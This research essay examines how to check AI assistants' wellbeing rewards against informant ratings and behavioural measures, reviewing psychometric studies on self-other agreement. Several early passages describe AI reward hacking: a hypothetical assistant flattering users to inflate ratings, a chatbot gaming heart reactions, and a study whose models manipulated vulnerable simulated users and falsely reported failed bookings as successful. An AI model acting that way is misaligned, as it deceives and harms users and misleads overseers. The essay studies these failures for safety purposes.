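# Checking self-reported user wellbeing against informants and behaviour

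## Why a wellbeing reward needs a second source

Subjective wellbeing is a person's own evaluation of how their life is going. Researchers measure it mostly by asking people, and some now want developers of conversational AI to train their assistants on the answers. Such training can teach an assistant to raise people's self-ratings without improving their wellbeing, and the self-ratings alone will not show whether this has happened. A cross-check compares them with a source less likely to share the same errors or influences, such as ratings by relatives and friends, or records of sleep, movement and social contact. Most of the evidence on these sources comes from wellbeing research that did not involve a trained assistant.

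Suppose a company asks its users every Sunday evening to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and trains its assistant to raise that rating. The assistant could help someone sleep better, patch up a quarrel or leave a bad job, but these take time. A quicker way is to bring up the user's good news from the week and pay them a compliment late on Sunday afternoon, so that they are still in a good mood when they answer. This leaves the user's life unchanged, but if ratings come out slightly higher after such conversations, training will strengthen the habit, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it. The case is hypothetical, but each part of it has a counterpart in published research.

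### What a rating measures

The Sunday rating is a self-report, meaning a person's own answer to a question about how their life is going or how they feel. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. Affect means pleasant and unpleasant feelings, at a moment or over a period. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey, measures both, and *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reproduces the wording. To measure life satisfaction, interviewers ask "All in all, how satisfied are you with your life at the moment?", with answers from 0 to 10. To measure affect, they ask how often in the last four weeks the person has felt angry, worried, happy or sad. Someone who has spent a miserable month nursing a parent might report a lot of worry and still rate their life satisfaction as 8. In another common instrument, the Satisfaction With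 Life Scale, people rate their agreement with each of five statements from 1 to 7. *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being* quotes one of them, "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life".

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) points out that there is no gold standard for checking these answers, as a tape measure is for reported height, because they concern the person's own evaluation. The answers can still be wrong, because people misremember their feelings, give weight to irrelevant things, struggle to turn a feeling into a number, or would rather not be honest. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence of validity, the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. For example, one happiness questionnaire includes the item "I think I look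 extremely attractive", which would lower its validity if the item measured looks instead of happiness.

Much of that indirect evidence consists of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores go together. For instance, people's ratings of their own wellbeing correlate at about .42 with ratings by others who know them. To compare groups, researchers often use the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). If one group averages a point more than another and the standard deviation is two points, d is 0.5.

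It also matters whether a correlation describes differences among people or changes in one person. Anić and Tončić (2024), in *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, prompted 88 students five times a day for a week to rate their feelings and their satisfaction with themselves. Students with more positive affect over the whole week were also more satisfied on average, a between-person correlation of .46. Individual students were more satisfied at moments when their positive affect was higher, with an average within-person correlation of .48. The two correlations are close here, but they can differ. For example, cheerful people could sleep longer than gloomy people even if an extra hour of sleep made nobody more cheerful. An assistant helps or harms its users by changing individual people, so a cross-check on it needs within-person evidence.

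Lucas judges self-reports favourably overall. A single life-satisfaction question has an estimated reliability (the share of differences in scores that is not measurement error) of roughly .67 to .75, and low scores predict suicidal behaviour, as one would expect if they reflected something real. But this evidence comes from surveys in which nobody was trying to raise the scores, so it supports using self-reports as a measure much more strongly than using them as a target to optimise.

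### How a rating becomes a reward

A reward is the number that a model is trained to increase. A weekly rating is hard to use directly as a reward because many messages may pass between ratings, and nothing shows which of them affected the rating. A developer can instead train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating from the conversation, and then train the assistant to raise the predicted rating.

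Meta has done this with a much simpler signal. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at .95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. The team then trained new versions on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% in live use. A weight three times as large raised it by 28% but lowered the helpfulness score more. When the team pushed the training too far, the model kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they end a chat on a warm note.

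This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. The reward model had correctly learned that hearts tend to come at goodbyes, and a more accurate predictor would have learned the same thing.

A silly farewell is harmless and easy to spot, but an earlier experiment produced worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from users simulated by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, the trained model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and treated everyone else properly. In a booking task, it claimed that failed bookings had gone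 through, because the user could not see the error. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual.

Williams and colleagues argue that all of this happens because a system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward. When the reward is a user's rating, the source is the user. The researchers designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how many real people are. It does show that a system can learn during training to find a small exploitable group while the average still looks fine.

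### How far mood moves the answer

Whether the Sunday trick would work depends on how much a passing mood changes people's judgements of their whole lives, which psychologists have debated for decades. The classic evidence is a 1983 paper by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, which reports two experiments with 61 and 84 participants. Schwarz and Clore later told the story behind it in *Mood as Information* (2003). In the laboratory experiment, students described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and then rated their life satisfaction. In the other, an interviewer phoned students on sunny or rainy days. Students reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people consult their current mood when judging their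 lives, and stop doing so once they notice where the mood came from. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, went further, arguing that people form these judgements on the spot and have no stable inner state to report.

The weather effect was very large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.69, so d was close to 1. He gives the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse as about 1.5 points. In later studies with far more people, weather made practically no difference to life satisfaction, either in 90,000 Australian survey answers or in an American sample of about a million. Schwarz replied that the 1983 study concerned mood and its misattribution, and that these large studies never measured mood. That is a fair point about those studies, but a weaker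 reply to Yap and colleagues (2017), who tested the effect of mood in nine replications with samples five to ten times the original size. By Lucas's account, their average effect was about 0.15, less than a tenth of the average in the older work.

The smaller estimate of mood's effect on self-reported wellbeing is better supported. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a d of 0.15 is about a quarter of a point. Surveys can tolerate that because moods mostly cancel out across respondents. It is more worrying for training, which strengthens whatever raises the reward on average, because one pleasant conversation that adds a quarter of a point takes far less effort than improving someone's life. The replications also used fixed procedures. An assistant that knows what cheers up a particular user might have a larger effect, though these experiments don't show whether it would.

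Some of this is easy to fix. In Anić and Tončić's student data, positive affect correlated at .51 with satisfaction at the same moment and at almost zero with satisfaction about three hours earlier or later. They asked about satisfaction with oneself, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a mood lift raises reported satisfaction only if it comes shortly before the question. Asking at random times would weaken this effect. Asking a neutral question first might too. In Gallup's American polling, questions about politics lowered the life-satisfaction answers that followed, and one intervening question about the person's own life removed the effect. Neither fix does much about an assistant that slowly teaches its users to rate their lives more generously.

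### What researchers now propose

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for every provider of language models to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They argue that current training rewards whatever pleases the user in the next turn, which favours agreement and reassurance. For example, a user who keeps asking whether an ambiguous romantic interest is "just busy" gets a comforting answer every time, and may go weeks without looking honestly at the situation. Under their proposal, users who agree to it would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate models and then, where the measures prove valid, to train them. For study-level evaluation, they name the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire about several aspects of flourishing, alongside outcomes specific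 to the decision at hand.

Because such answers are slow and sparse, Anderson and colleagues also discuss denser signals. Developers could score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. They could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most resource-intensive option is to compare whole conversations by the regret or clarity that followed. Anderson and colleagues warn that optimising a proxy can miss the real objective. In response to the objection that long-term measurement is noisy and intrusive, they call for minimal signals that preserve privacy.

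A three-week delay would defeat the Sunday trick, but the same user would still answer the follow-up. If they talk to the assistant every day, it will have had three weeks to shape how they see things.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, come closer to asking for a second source. They call for measurement that goes beyond self-reports collected after the fact, and for training that uses long-term measures as a reward or as a constraint the model must not violate. They mainly have in mind estimating a user's state, and its drift over months, from what the user writes to the chatbot. They acknowledge that models that infer psychological states from language are weak approximations outside the setting that produced them, and that a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it. These conversations are also difficult to use as a cross-check because the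 assistant writes the other half, and can steer what a user talks about more easily than it can steer an answer on a form.

Current practice relies heavily on self-report questionnaires. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials so far. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Participants filled in ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and wellbeing before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. About 75% of those who got personal advice said they had followed it. The advice group's combined score was slightly lower than the control group's right after the conversation (by 0.09),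 and the difference had gone by the follow-up.

The trial was carefully designed and about 95% of participants came back, but it relied on self-reports for every wellbeing outcome and for whether people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues note that people who say they followed the advice may also tend to say they feel better, perhaps because they think the study expects it. If one unit of the combined score is close to one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, the disputed mood effect of 0.15 is small but still larger than any difference the trial detected between its randomised groups. A developer who saw ratings rise by that much could not tell from the ratings alone whether users were better off or had just been in a good mood when asked.

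### What a cross-check has to do

A second source can help with this only if it tracks wellbeing, responds when wellbeing changes, and is hard for the assistant to influence. A daily step count might not track wellbeing, since a postman's count could depend more on his round than on his state of mind. Household income tracks life satisfaction to some extent across people, but it will barely change in the three weeks after someone's life starts to go wrong. A diary that the user writes with the assistant's help could meet both of these criteria and still be useless here, because the assistant would have influenced every entry.

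## How closely relatives and friends agree with self-reports

The most obvious source to check self-reports against is someone who knows the user. A wife, for example, sees her husband at different times of the day and week, and developers have not trained the assistant to please her. Psychologists call the person who does the rating, such as a relative, partner or friend, the informant, and the person being rated the target. Informants' ratings agree only moderately with self-ratings. This could be because informants are poor judges of how the target's life is going, or because targets are imperfect judges of it themselves.

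### How researchers collect the ratings

Informants usually answer the same questions as the person they are rating, but in the third person. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, recruited 335 students in Toronto who lived with both biological parents. Each family member rated their own life and the lives of the other two over the past six months. For example, the father rated how close his life was to his ideal, and the student rated the statement "In most ways my father thinks that his life is close to his ideal". Families who came to the laboratory answered in separate rooms. Families who answered at home were told to do the same, and each person sealed their questionnaire in an envelope and signed across the flap.

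The wording asks the student to judge what her father thinks of his life, which may differ from what she thinks of it. This keeps both ratings on the same subject, since he may love a job that she would hate. But if an assistant has talked him into an inflated view of his life, a perceptive daughter will report that view. The two ratings will then agree, so the cross-check will miss the inflation. The questions about affect are probably less exposed to this problem, because they ask how often he feels pleasant or unpleasant, and she can judge that partly from his face and voice.

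In other studies, participants choose their own informants, and many end up with none. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022) invited 697 German-speaking adults to name up to six people who could rate them. Only 160 got any ratings, and lonelier participants had fewer informants (an average correlation of −.23). In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues started with 73,266 Estonian speakers and kept the 20,886 who had a sufficiently complete rating from an informant. The people they left out were slightly less satisfied with their lives (d = 0.14).

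Some of this selection seems to happen before any invitation goes out. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, people who sought ratings were more open and agreeable than those who didn't, but their personality made no difference to whether the informants they invited replied. A company that relied on informants would probably learn least about its loneliest users, who may be the ones it most needs to check on.

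### How much the ratings agree

Self-informant agreement is the correlation between people's self-ratings and their informants' ratings of them. The average was .42 in a 2009 meta-analysis of 81 correlations from 44 samples, with a total of 8,897 people. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for positive affect, and lowest for negative affect. It was also higher when the people being rated were older, and in studies that used several informants or several questions.

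Agreement tends to be higher with several informants or questions because the quirks of each partly cancel out. Mõttus and colleagues measured life satisfaction with three statements, such as "Am happy with my life". The correlations between targets and informants were .36 to .42 for single statements and .48 for the combined score. Mõttus and colleagues note that if each set of ratings were split into a low, a middle and a high third, a correlation of about .50 would mean that target and informant agreed on the third only about half the time. Random sorting would make them agree a third of the time.

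Agreement can be somewhat higher with many informants. In *Subjective Well-Being* (2009), a reprint of a 1993 paper, Sandvik, Diener and Seidlitz recruited at least seven informants for each of about 130 students at the University of Illinois, including at least three relatives and three friends. The informants sent their ratings straight to the researchers. Their average rating correlated between .34 and .58 with four self-report scales, and .52 with the student's average mood over 42 nightly reports.

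*Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) compares overall ratings of wellbeing with day reconstruction, in which people go back over a day episode by episode and rate how they felt. In two studies, informants agreed with the overall ratings at least as well as with day reconstruction, and the overall ratings were more stable over a month. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people giving overall ratings mostly report their current mood. The comparison concerns people's typical level of wellbeing, though, and a day or two is a small sample of that.

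The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of measure. Mund and colleagues also had 608 couples rate themselves and each other. Agreement between partners was .42 to .55 on questionnaires that mostly avoid the word "lonely", but only .22 on the statement "I feel lonely". People's ratings of their partner on that statement hardly correlated even with their own questionnaire ratings of the partner (.07 to .15). Mund and colleagues suggest that calling your partner lonely may threaten your view of yourself. People did seem to know more about their partner's loneliness than they would say directly. Most of their questionnaire ratings correlated at .42 to .44 with the partner's own answer to "I feel lonely", about twice as strongly as their direct ratings did. A company might therefore learn more by asking a husband how often his wife seems left out than by asking whether she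 is unhappy.

Correlations also don't show whether informants' ratings are too high or too low on average, and this seems to vary with the informant. In the couples, people rated their partners as lonelier than the partners rated themselves, by 0.14 to 0.31 standard deviations. In the first sample, where about half of the informants were friends, most scales showed almost no difference. Earlier studies found that parents and friends tend to underestimate loneliness. For broad personality traits, *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which covers 33,033 people, reports an average difference close to zero. If a user's own loneliness rating is higher than her mother's rating of her, the gap may therefore have nothing to do with an assistant.

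### What one rating is worth

Zou and colleagues treated self-reports and informant reports as imperfect, indirect measures of wellbeing, and used the three-person families to estimate how accurate each was. The correlation of .42 is discouraging if self-reports are assumed to be correct, but this approach allows for error in both.

Every family member rated every target on four measures: life satisfaction, average satisfaction with six areas of life such as health and friendships, positive affect and negative affect. Zou and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each score into three parts. The valid part is what different people's ratings of the same target have in common. Rater bias is one person's general tendency to rate favourably or unfavourably across all four measures. The rest is error specific to one answer.

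Studies need to allow for rater bias, because different measures can correlate more strongly when the same person supplies both. Gere and Schimmack (2011) found a similar pattern in 97 married couples who rated themselves and each other. For example, a student who has had a good week may rate her father's life, health and mood all a little higher.

In the model, only about a third of the differences in a single rating reflect differences in wellbeing, a share psychologists call the valid variance. The rest is bias or error. A self-rating of life satisfaction correlates at .60 with the life satisfaction that all the raters' scores have in common, and life satisfaction correlates at .96 with overall wellbeing. Multiplying the two correlations gives .58, and squaring that gives about 33%.

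Zou and colleagues estimated that a person's rating of their own wellbeing is about as valid as a rating by one close relative. They fitted their model twice, once allowing validity to differ between kinds of rater and once requiring it to be the same for all. The simpler, equal-validity version still fitted well, and it scored 109 points better on an index that penalises needless complexity, where a difference of ten already counts as very strong evidence.

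Two ratings can be equally valid and still agree only modestly. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings is the product of their correlations with the truth. Two ratings that each correlate at .60 with the truth will therefore correlate with each other at .60 × .60, or .36.

A correlation of .36 could also come from a very good self-rating (.90) and a poor informant (.40), because .90 × .40 = .36. Distinguishing these cases requires a third rater. If both informants were that poor, they would correlate with each other at only .16 (.40 × .40). If all three raters were equally good, each pair would correlate at .36. In general, the valid variance of the self-rating is its correlation with one informant times its correlation with the other, divided by the correlation between the two informants. Zou and colleagues' full model is more elaborate but relies on the same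 kind of comparison.

Adding informants makes wellbeing scores much more accurate, because informants make different errors. Zou and colleagues calculated that a combined score from one person's self-ratings correlates at .62 with wellbeing, while a score averaged over three informants correlates at .77, which raises valid variance from 38% to 59%. Adding the self-ratings to the three informants' scores brings the correlation to .81. The .77 is a projection, because only two relatives of each target took part, and it will be too high if informants share biases that the model leaves out.

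### Correcting for the disagreement

Mõttus and colleagues used a similar approach to estimate how strongly life satisfaction correlates with personality. If the same person rates both, a cheerful outlook can raise both ratings and inflate the correlation, while random error in each rating lowers it. To deal with both problems, they correlated one rater's score for a person's satisfaction with another rater's score for that person's personality, then corrected for imperfect agreement between the raters.

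For example, targets' ratings of their own satisfaction correlated at .21 with informants' ratings of their emotional stability, the tendency to stay calm and not to worry. With the raters swapped, the correlation was .28. Target and informant ratings correlated at .48 for satisfaction and .56 for emotional stability. The corrected estimate of the correlation between satisfaction and emotional stability is the square root of .21 × .28, divided by the square root of .48 × .56, or about .47.

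The corrections can be large. When Mõttus and colleagues used one rater's answers to 136 personality questions to predict the other rater's rating of life satisfaction, the predictions correlated with the ratings at about .46. After correction the figure was .88, which would mean that personality accounts for more than three quarters of the differences in life satisfaction. Schimmack reanalysed the same Estonian data along with four other datasets in *Personality and Life-Satisfaction* and put the share at about half. One of his objections is that the satisfaction question was placed among the personality questions, which may have changed how people answered it.

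Two competent analyses that used some of the same ratings reached very different results, so it would be unwise to rely on corrected figures. Which analysis is right about personality matters little for cross-checking an assistant. The corrections also apply to correlations across a whole population, not to individual ratings, so if a developer asks a user's brother how she is doing, they don't make his answer any more accurate.

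### When informants' errors are not independent

All of these calculations assume that different raters make unrelated errors. Schimmack explicitly treats what raters share as valid and what only one of them reports as error. The assumption is doubtful in families. Zou and colleagues found that mothers' and fathers' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with students' ratings. Worse ratings by students didn't seem to explain this, because students' ratings agreed better with the targets' self-ratings than parents' ratings did. Zou and colleagues concluded that parents probably share biases.

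When informants share a bias, their ratings appear more valid than they are and the self-rating appears less valid. Suppose again that a self-rating and two informants' ratings each have a valid variance of 36%, and that each pair correlates at .36. Now suppose the informants are parents who talk about their son every evening, and this raises the correlation between their ratings to .50. The calculation would then give a valid variance of 26% for the son's self-rating and 50% for each parent's rating, although nobody's judgement has become better or worse. Zou and colleagues list shared bias among their study's limitations and suggest combining parents with friends as informants.

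Informants from different parts of someone's life agree less than informants from the same part. In the Illinois study, two relatives' ratings of a student correlated at .65 on average and two friends' at .49, but a relative's and a friend's at only .32. Sandvik and colleagues offer two explanations. Most of the students had lived away from home for several years, so their relatives and friends knew them from different periods and settings. Or relatives may talk to each other about the student, and friends may do the same, until each group settles on a common view. If so, seven informants provide much less information than seven independent ones would.

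Informants' ratings are a weaker check on self-reports if their opinions come from the person they are rating. If a man tells his sister every week that life is great, both of them will probably rate his wellbeing highly, whether or not it is true. Anything that changed what he says about his life, including an assistant, could then change both ratings. Separate rooms and sealed envelopes prevent people from copying answers on the day, but they don't remove the influence of years of earlier conversations.

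Repetition probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. People rate their partners as lonelier than the partners rate themselves, which would be strange if they were only repeating what they had heard. Sandvik and colleagues also gave students a test in which they chose between words for feelings and words for character traits. The words were matched overall for how flattering they were, so that wanting to look good would hardly affect the score. Informants' ratings correlated at .36 with this test and at .34 with the balance of good and bad events that students could recall in a few minutes. Informants who had only heard a cheerful story should predict both results poorly. These correlations are lower than those for most of the ordinary happiness scales, but that is weak evidence of repetition, because both tests also correlated less with the study's other measures.

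Informants could also be judging character. A mother who knows that her son is a cheerful person can rate his life satisfaction fairly accurately without knowing how his year has gone. Mõttus and colleagues considered this possibility and repeated their analysis without informant ratings of satisfaction. Personality still predicted satisfaction well, with a corrected correlation of up to .83. This supports their conclusion about personality, but it does not settle whether informants see satisfaction itself or infer it from character. An informant who only infers it might agree well with the target but not notice a bad month.

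*An other perspective on personality* (2010), a set of meta-analyses covering 44,178 people, found that frequent contact makes informants somewhat more accurate about personality, but that large gains require a close relationship. Closeness helped particularly with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability. Earlier loneliness research that Mund and colleagues review fits this pattern. Among people in a relationship, agreement with self-reports was .66 for partners, .43 for parents and .37 for friends. But partners are also the most likely to have heard the person say how things are going, so some of the higher agreement may be repetition rather than independent evidence.

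Friends and relatives may also be good at different questions. In an earlier study with friends as informants, the average of several ratings of specific areas, such as work and health, was more valid than a single rating of overall life satisfaction. Zou and colleagues found the two about equally valid when the informants were relatives. They suggest that relatives may be better at the overall judgement, which may be harder to make. If so, a company would do better to ask a user's friends about particular areas of life, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

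### Whether the person has the last word

Many people will object to the whole comparison because, as Lucas argues, self-report is the natural way to measure wellbeing if wellbeing is the person's own evaluation. A man might be quietly content with a life that his family finds dull, and rate it 9 while they all guess that he would say 6. Zou and colleagues' method would count most of the difference as his error, because only he gives the higher rating, even though he may be the only one who is right.

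There is a serious objection to the claim that self-ratings and informants' ratings are equally valid. The calculation behind it counts only knowledge that someone else shares, so it cannot detect an advantage that comes from private knowledge. Zou and colleagues showed only that the two kinds of rating are about equally good at capturing the part of wellbeing that others can see.

Mõttus and colleagues reply that people have no special standing as judges of their own life satisfaction. Informants agree with targets about life satisfaction roughly as well as they do about personality, and most psychologists accept that other people can judge personality. Self-rated satisfaction also correlates with informant-rated personality about as strongly as informant-rated satisfaction correlates with self-rated personality, which they take to suggest that the two satisfaction ratings contain similar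 amounts of information. But these correlations would also match if people judged both their own satisfaction and their own personality better than informants do, because each correlation pairs one self-rating with one informant rating. The result therefore rules out a self-knowledge advantage specific to satisfaction, but people may still know themselves better in general.

Sandvik and colleagues make a more modest and more defensible argument. Even if only the person being rated has access to a feeling, their self-rating may not match it, partly because admitting unhappiness can feel like admitting failure. Someone can also be the final authority on whether they are satisfied and still give an answer they would disagree with a few days later. Informants have seen the person's expressions and heard their tone of voice over a long time, and these are harder to control than an answer on a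 form.

An informant can serve as a cross-check without knowing better than the user, as long as the informant's errors have different causes from the user's. It would be easier to judge whether informants do know better on some points by comparing both sets of ratings with something that neither person rated. For personality, *An other perspective on personality* reports that other people's ratings predict grades and job performance considerably better than self-ratings do. Wellbeing research had little comparable evidence in 2013, when Zou and colleagues knew of no study that had compared self-ratings with informants' ratings after events such as divorce or job loss.

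## Whether relatives and friends notice change

A divorce or a lost job is a good test of informants because it changes how someone's life is going, and a wellbeing reward depends on change. Raters can rank people's wellbeing in the same order and still disagree about who improved.

Suppose Anna rates her life 8 in March and 8 again in June, while Ben rates his 4 and then 5. Anna's sister rates Anna's life 8 and then 9, and Ben's brother rates Ben's 5 and then 4. Anna scores higher than Ben in both months, whether we use the self-ratings or the informants' ratings. But the self-ratings show improvement only for Ben, while the informants' ratings show it only for Anna.

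Raters agree less about change than about current wellbeing partly because of arithmetic. Subtracting an earlier rating from a later one usefully removes a rater's steady bias, but it also removes the lasting differences between people, on which raters mostly agree, and leaves the random error of two ratings instead of one. Suppose wellbeing accounts for 40% of the variance in each rating, steady bias for 30% and random error for 30%. If two raters' biases and random errors are unrelated, their ratings correlate at .40. If wellbeing in March correlates at .80 with wellbeing in June, the variance of true change is 2 × .40 × (1 − .80), or .16. The error variance in each rater's change score is 2 × .30, or .60. The two change scores therefore correlate at .16 ÷ (.16 + .60), or about .21, even though neither rater has become less perceptive.

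Changes in two measures also correlate less strongly than their levels when the same person reports both. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, 4,999 people completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale twice, six years apart. Changes in their life satisfaction correlated at .26 with changes in their mental health and at −.30 with changes in their anxiety, and both correlations were weaker than those between the levels. A low correlation between changes in a user's ratings and changes in an informant's ratings is therefore weak evidence that the informant wasn't paying attention.

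### What repeated ratings show

Most of the evidence on informants comes from personality research. Personality tends to change slowly, so informants might judge a friend's mood more accurately than these studies suggest. They might judge life satisfaction less accurately, because it is harder to see from outside.

Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed students at an American university from their first year to their third. They began with 259 students and collected ratings four times over about 18 months. Each student named informants who knew them well, mostly friends and relatives. To measure change, the researchers fitted a straight line through each student's self-ratings and another through one informant's ratings. Self-ratings and informants' ratings correlated strongly at the start, but the students'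 slopes did not correlate significantly with the informants' slopes on any of 17 measures of change.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 176 students had usable informant ratings, and in a sample that size a correlation below about .15 can't reach significance. There was also little change to agree on. The averages hardly moved, and on nine of ten narrow traits the informants' ratings didn't clearly show that some students were changing more than others. Nguyen and colleagues add that friends may need more time to revise their view of someone.

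In *Personality change*, Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2020) found far more agreement between self-reported and informant-reported change among older adults. The 1,630 participants, whose average age was 62.5, and their informants rated the participants on five broad traits three times over at least six years. The correlations ranged from .53 for agreeableness to .88 for neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability), as quoted by Lenhausen, van Scheppingen and Bleidorn in *Self–other agreement in personality development in romantic couples*.

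The longer period gave people more chance to change and informants more chance to notice. Oltmanns and colleagues also used a statistical model that separates steady change from the random error in single ratings, so the .88 estimates how well two nearly error-free measures of change would agree. A company that subtracted one actual rating from another should expect much lower agreement.

On average, though, participants reported becoming less open to experience, and their informants didn't report this. Informants reported declines in agreeableness and conscientiousness that the participants didn't report. Informants may therefore be able to tell who has changed more than others without being right about whether a trait has risen or fallen on average.

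At the end of the study, Oltmanns and colleagues also asked participants and informants how much the participant had changed. The two groups agreed only modestly, and one group's recollection of change was only weakly related to the change in the other group's ratings. This suggests it is better to ask a user's brother in March and again in June how she is doing than to ask him in June whether she is happier than she used to be.

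Lenhausen and colleagues had 255 young Dutch couples rate themselves and each other four times over 18 months. Partners agreed moderately about change in emotional stability (.51) and agreeableness (.36). On the other three traits, people differed too little in how they changed for the researchers to estimate agreement. The researchers note that partners might agree because one has noticed a real change in the other, or because both have come to believe in a change that never happened.

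Agreement was much weaker in an earlier study of newlyweds. Over two years, self-reported and spouse-reported change correlated at about .20 for conscientiousness and neuroticism, and at close to zero for the other traits. Spouses rated each other lower on most traits over time, but their self-ratings did not decline. Couples whose marital satisfaction fell further reported more negative changes. Similarly, a wife might rate her husband's wellbeing lower because her feelings about him have changed.

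*Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* comes closer to the missing test by studying divorce and job loss, though it too concerns personality. Nearly all the effects of life events appeared in self-reports or informant reports but not both, even though the two kinds of report agreed well about people's traits. One of the few effects that appeared in both was lower extraversion after failure.

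### A trial with a chatbot coach

Unlike the studies above, *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a way to change people. In a smartphone app called PEACH, a chatbot coached people for three months towards a change of their choice, such as becoming more outgoing or more organised. The chatbot followed prewritten rules, and nobody had trained it to raise ratings. The trial had 1,523 participants, some of whom had to wait a month before starting. Friends, relatives and partners also rated the participants' personality.

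People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and their observers reported an increase of 0.35. People who wanted less of a trait reported a decrease of 0.58, while their observers reported a decrease of 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The changes in self-ratings and observer ratings lasted at least three months after the coaching ended.

These results are encouraging for the use of informants, but they concern personality, not wellbeing. The researchers planned to ask participants, but not observers, about the participants' life satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether friends notice when someone becomes more satisfied with life. The waiting group waited only a month, so there is no uncoached group for comparison over the full three months.

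Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, reanalysed the data to see which parts of each trait had changed. They could use only the 552 people who had filled in the questionnaire at the end, 36% of those who started, and they had observers' ratings for 342 people. Before the coaching, observers saw much the same differences as the participants did. People who wanted to be less prone to negative emotions rated themselves as far more anxious than the other participants did (d = 1.20), and their observers agreed (0.99). By the end, their own anxiety ratings had fallen by 0.57 but the observers' by only 0.22, and three months later the falls were 0.89 and 0.31. Neither fall in the observers' ratings was significant in such a small group.

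Participants and observers disagreed about which parts of extraversion had changed. Participants who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable (0.89) but not significantly more assertive. Observers reported no significant change in sociability, but three months after the coaching they reported more assertiveness (0.40). That increase in assertiveness could easily be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

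Olaru and colleagues suggest two reasons why close observers might miss a real change. Most had probably known the participant for years and could have taken new behaviour for a passing phase. Some of the change may also have happened out of their sight. Friends may not notice, for example, that someone has become much more organised at work. The researchers propose recruiting newer acquaintances or matching the informant to the change, such as by asking partners about negative emotions. Matching seems more promising for wellbeing, because new acquaintances know little about how the participant feels, even though they have no earlier impression to revise.

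The participants could equally have overstated their progress. The app was designed to show them a green light when a week of daily self-ratings had moved far enough towards their goal, and to have them reflect on themselves every evening. Olaru and colleagues note that such reflection may change how people interpret the questions. The answers about depression give some reason to take this possibility seriously. People who wanted fewer negative emotions reported feeling more secure and staying more optimistic after setbacks, but not being sad or depressed less often. Olaru and colleagues interpret this as better coping and self-acceptance, and they may well be right. But the same pattern would be expected if the coaching had mainly changed how people describe themselves, and the smaller changes reported by observers don't show which explanation is correct.

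### Life satisfaction after an exercise programme

*Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning* (Chrystal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which both participants and informants rated the participants' life satisfaction. The trial began with 273 older adults, aged 68 on average, who were to exercise under supervision three times a week for 16 weeks. The informants were mostly partners and relatives, and had known the participants for 33 years on average. They answered a third-person version of the Satisfaction With Life Scale by telephone at the start and end of the trial.

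Only 117 informants took part at the start and 84 at the end, fewer than one for every three people who entered the trial. The researchers paid participants up to $300 but paid informants nothing extra, which may have kept informant numbers low. A company that asks busy relatives to rate someone every few months, without a laboratory or study coordinator behind the request, may well get even fewer to take part.

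At the start, participants' and informants' ratings of the participants' wellbeing both averaged 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants whose informants had rated them a point higher at the start rated themselves 0.17 points higher at the end, after allowing for their own earlier ratings. The participants' first ratings did not predict the informants' later ones. Chrystal and colleagues suggest that informants may notice something about a person's wellbeing before the person does.

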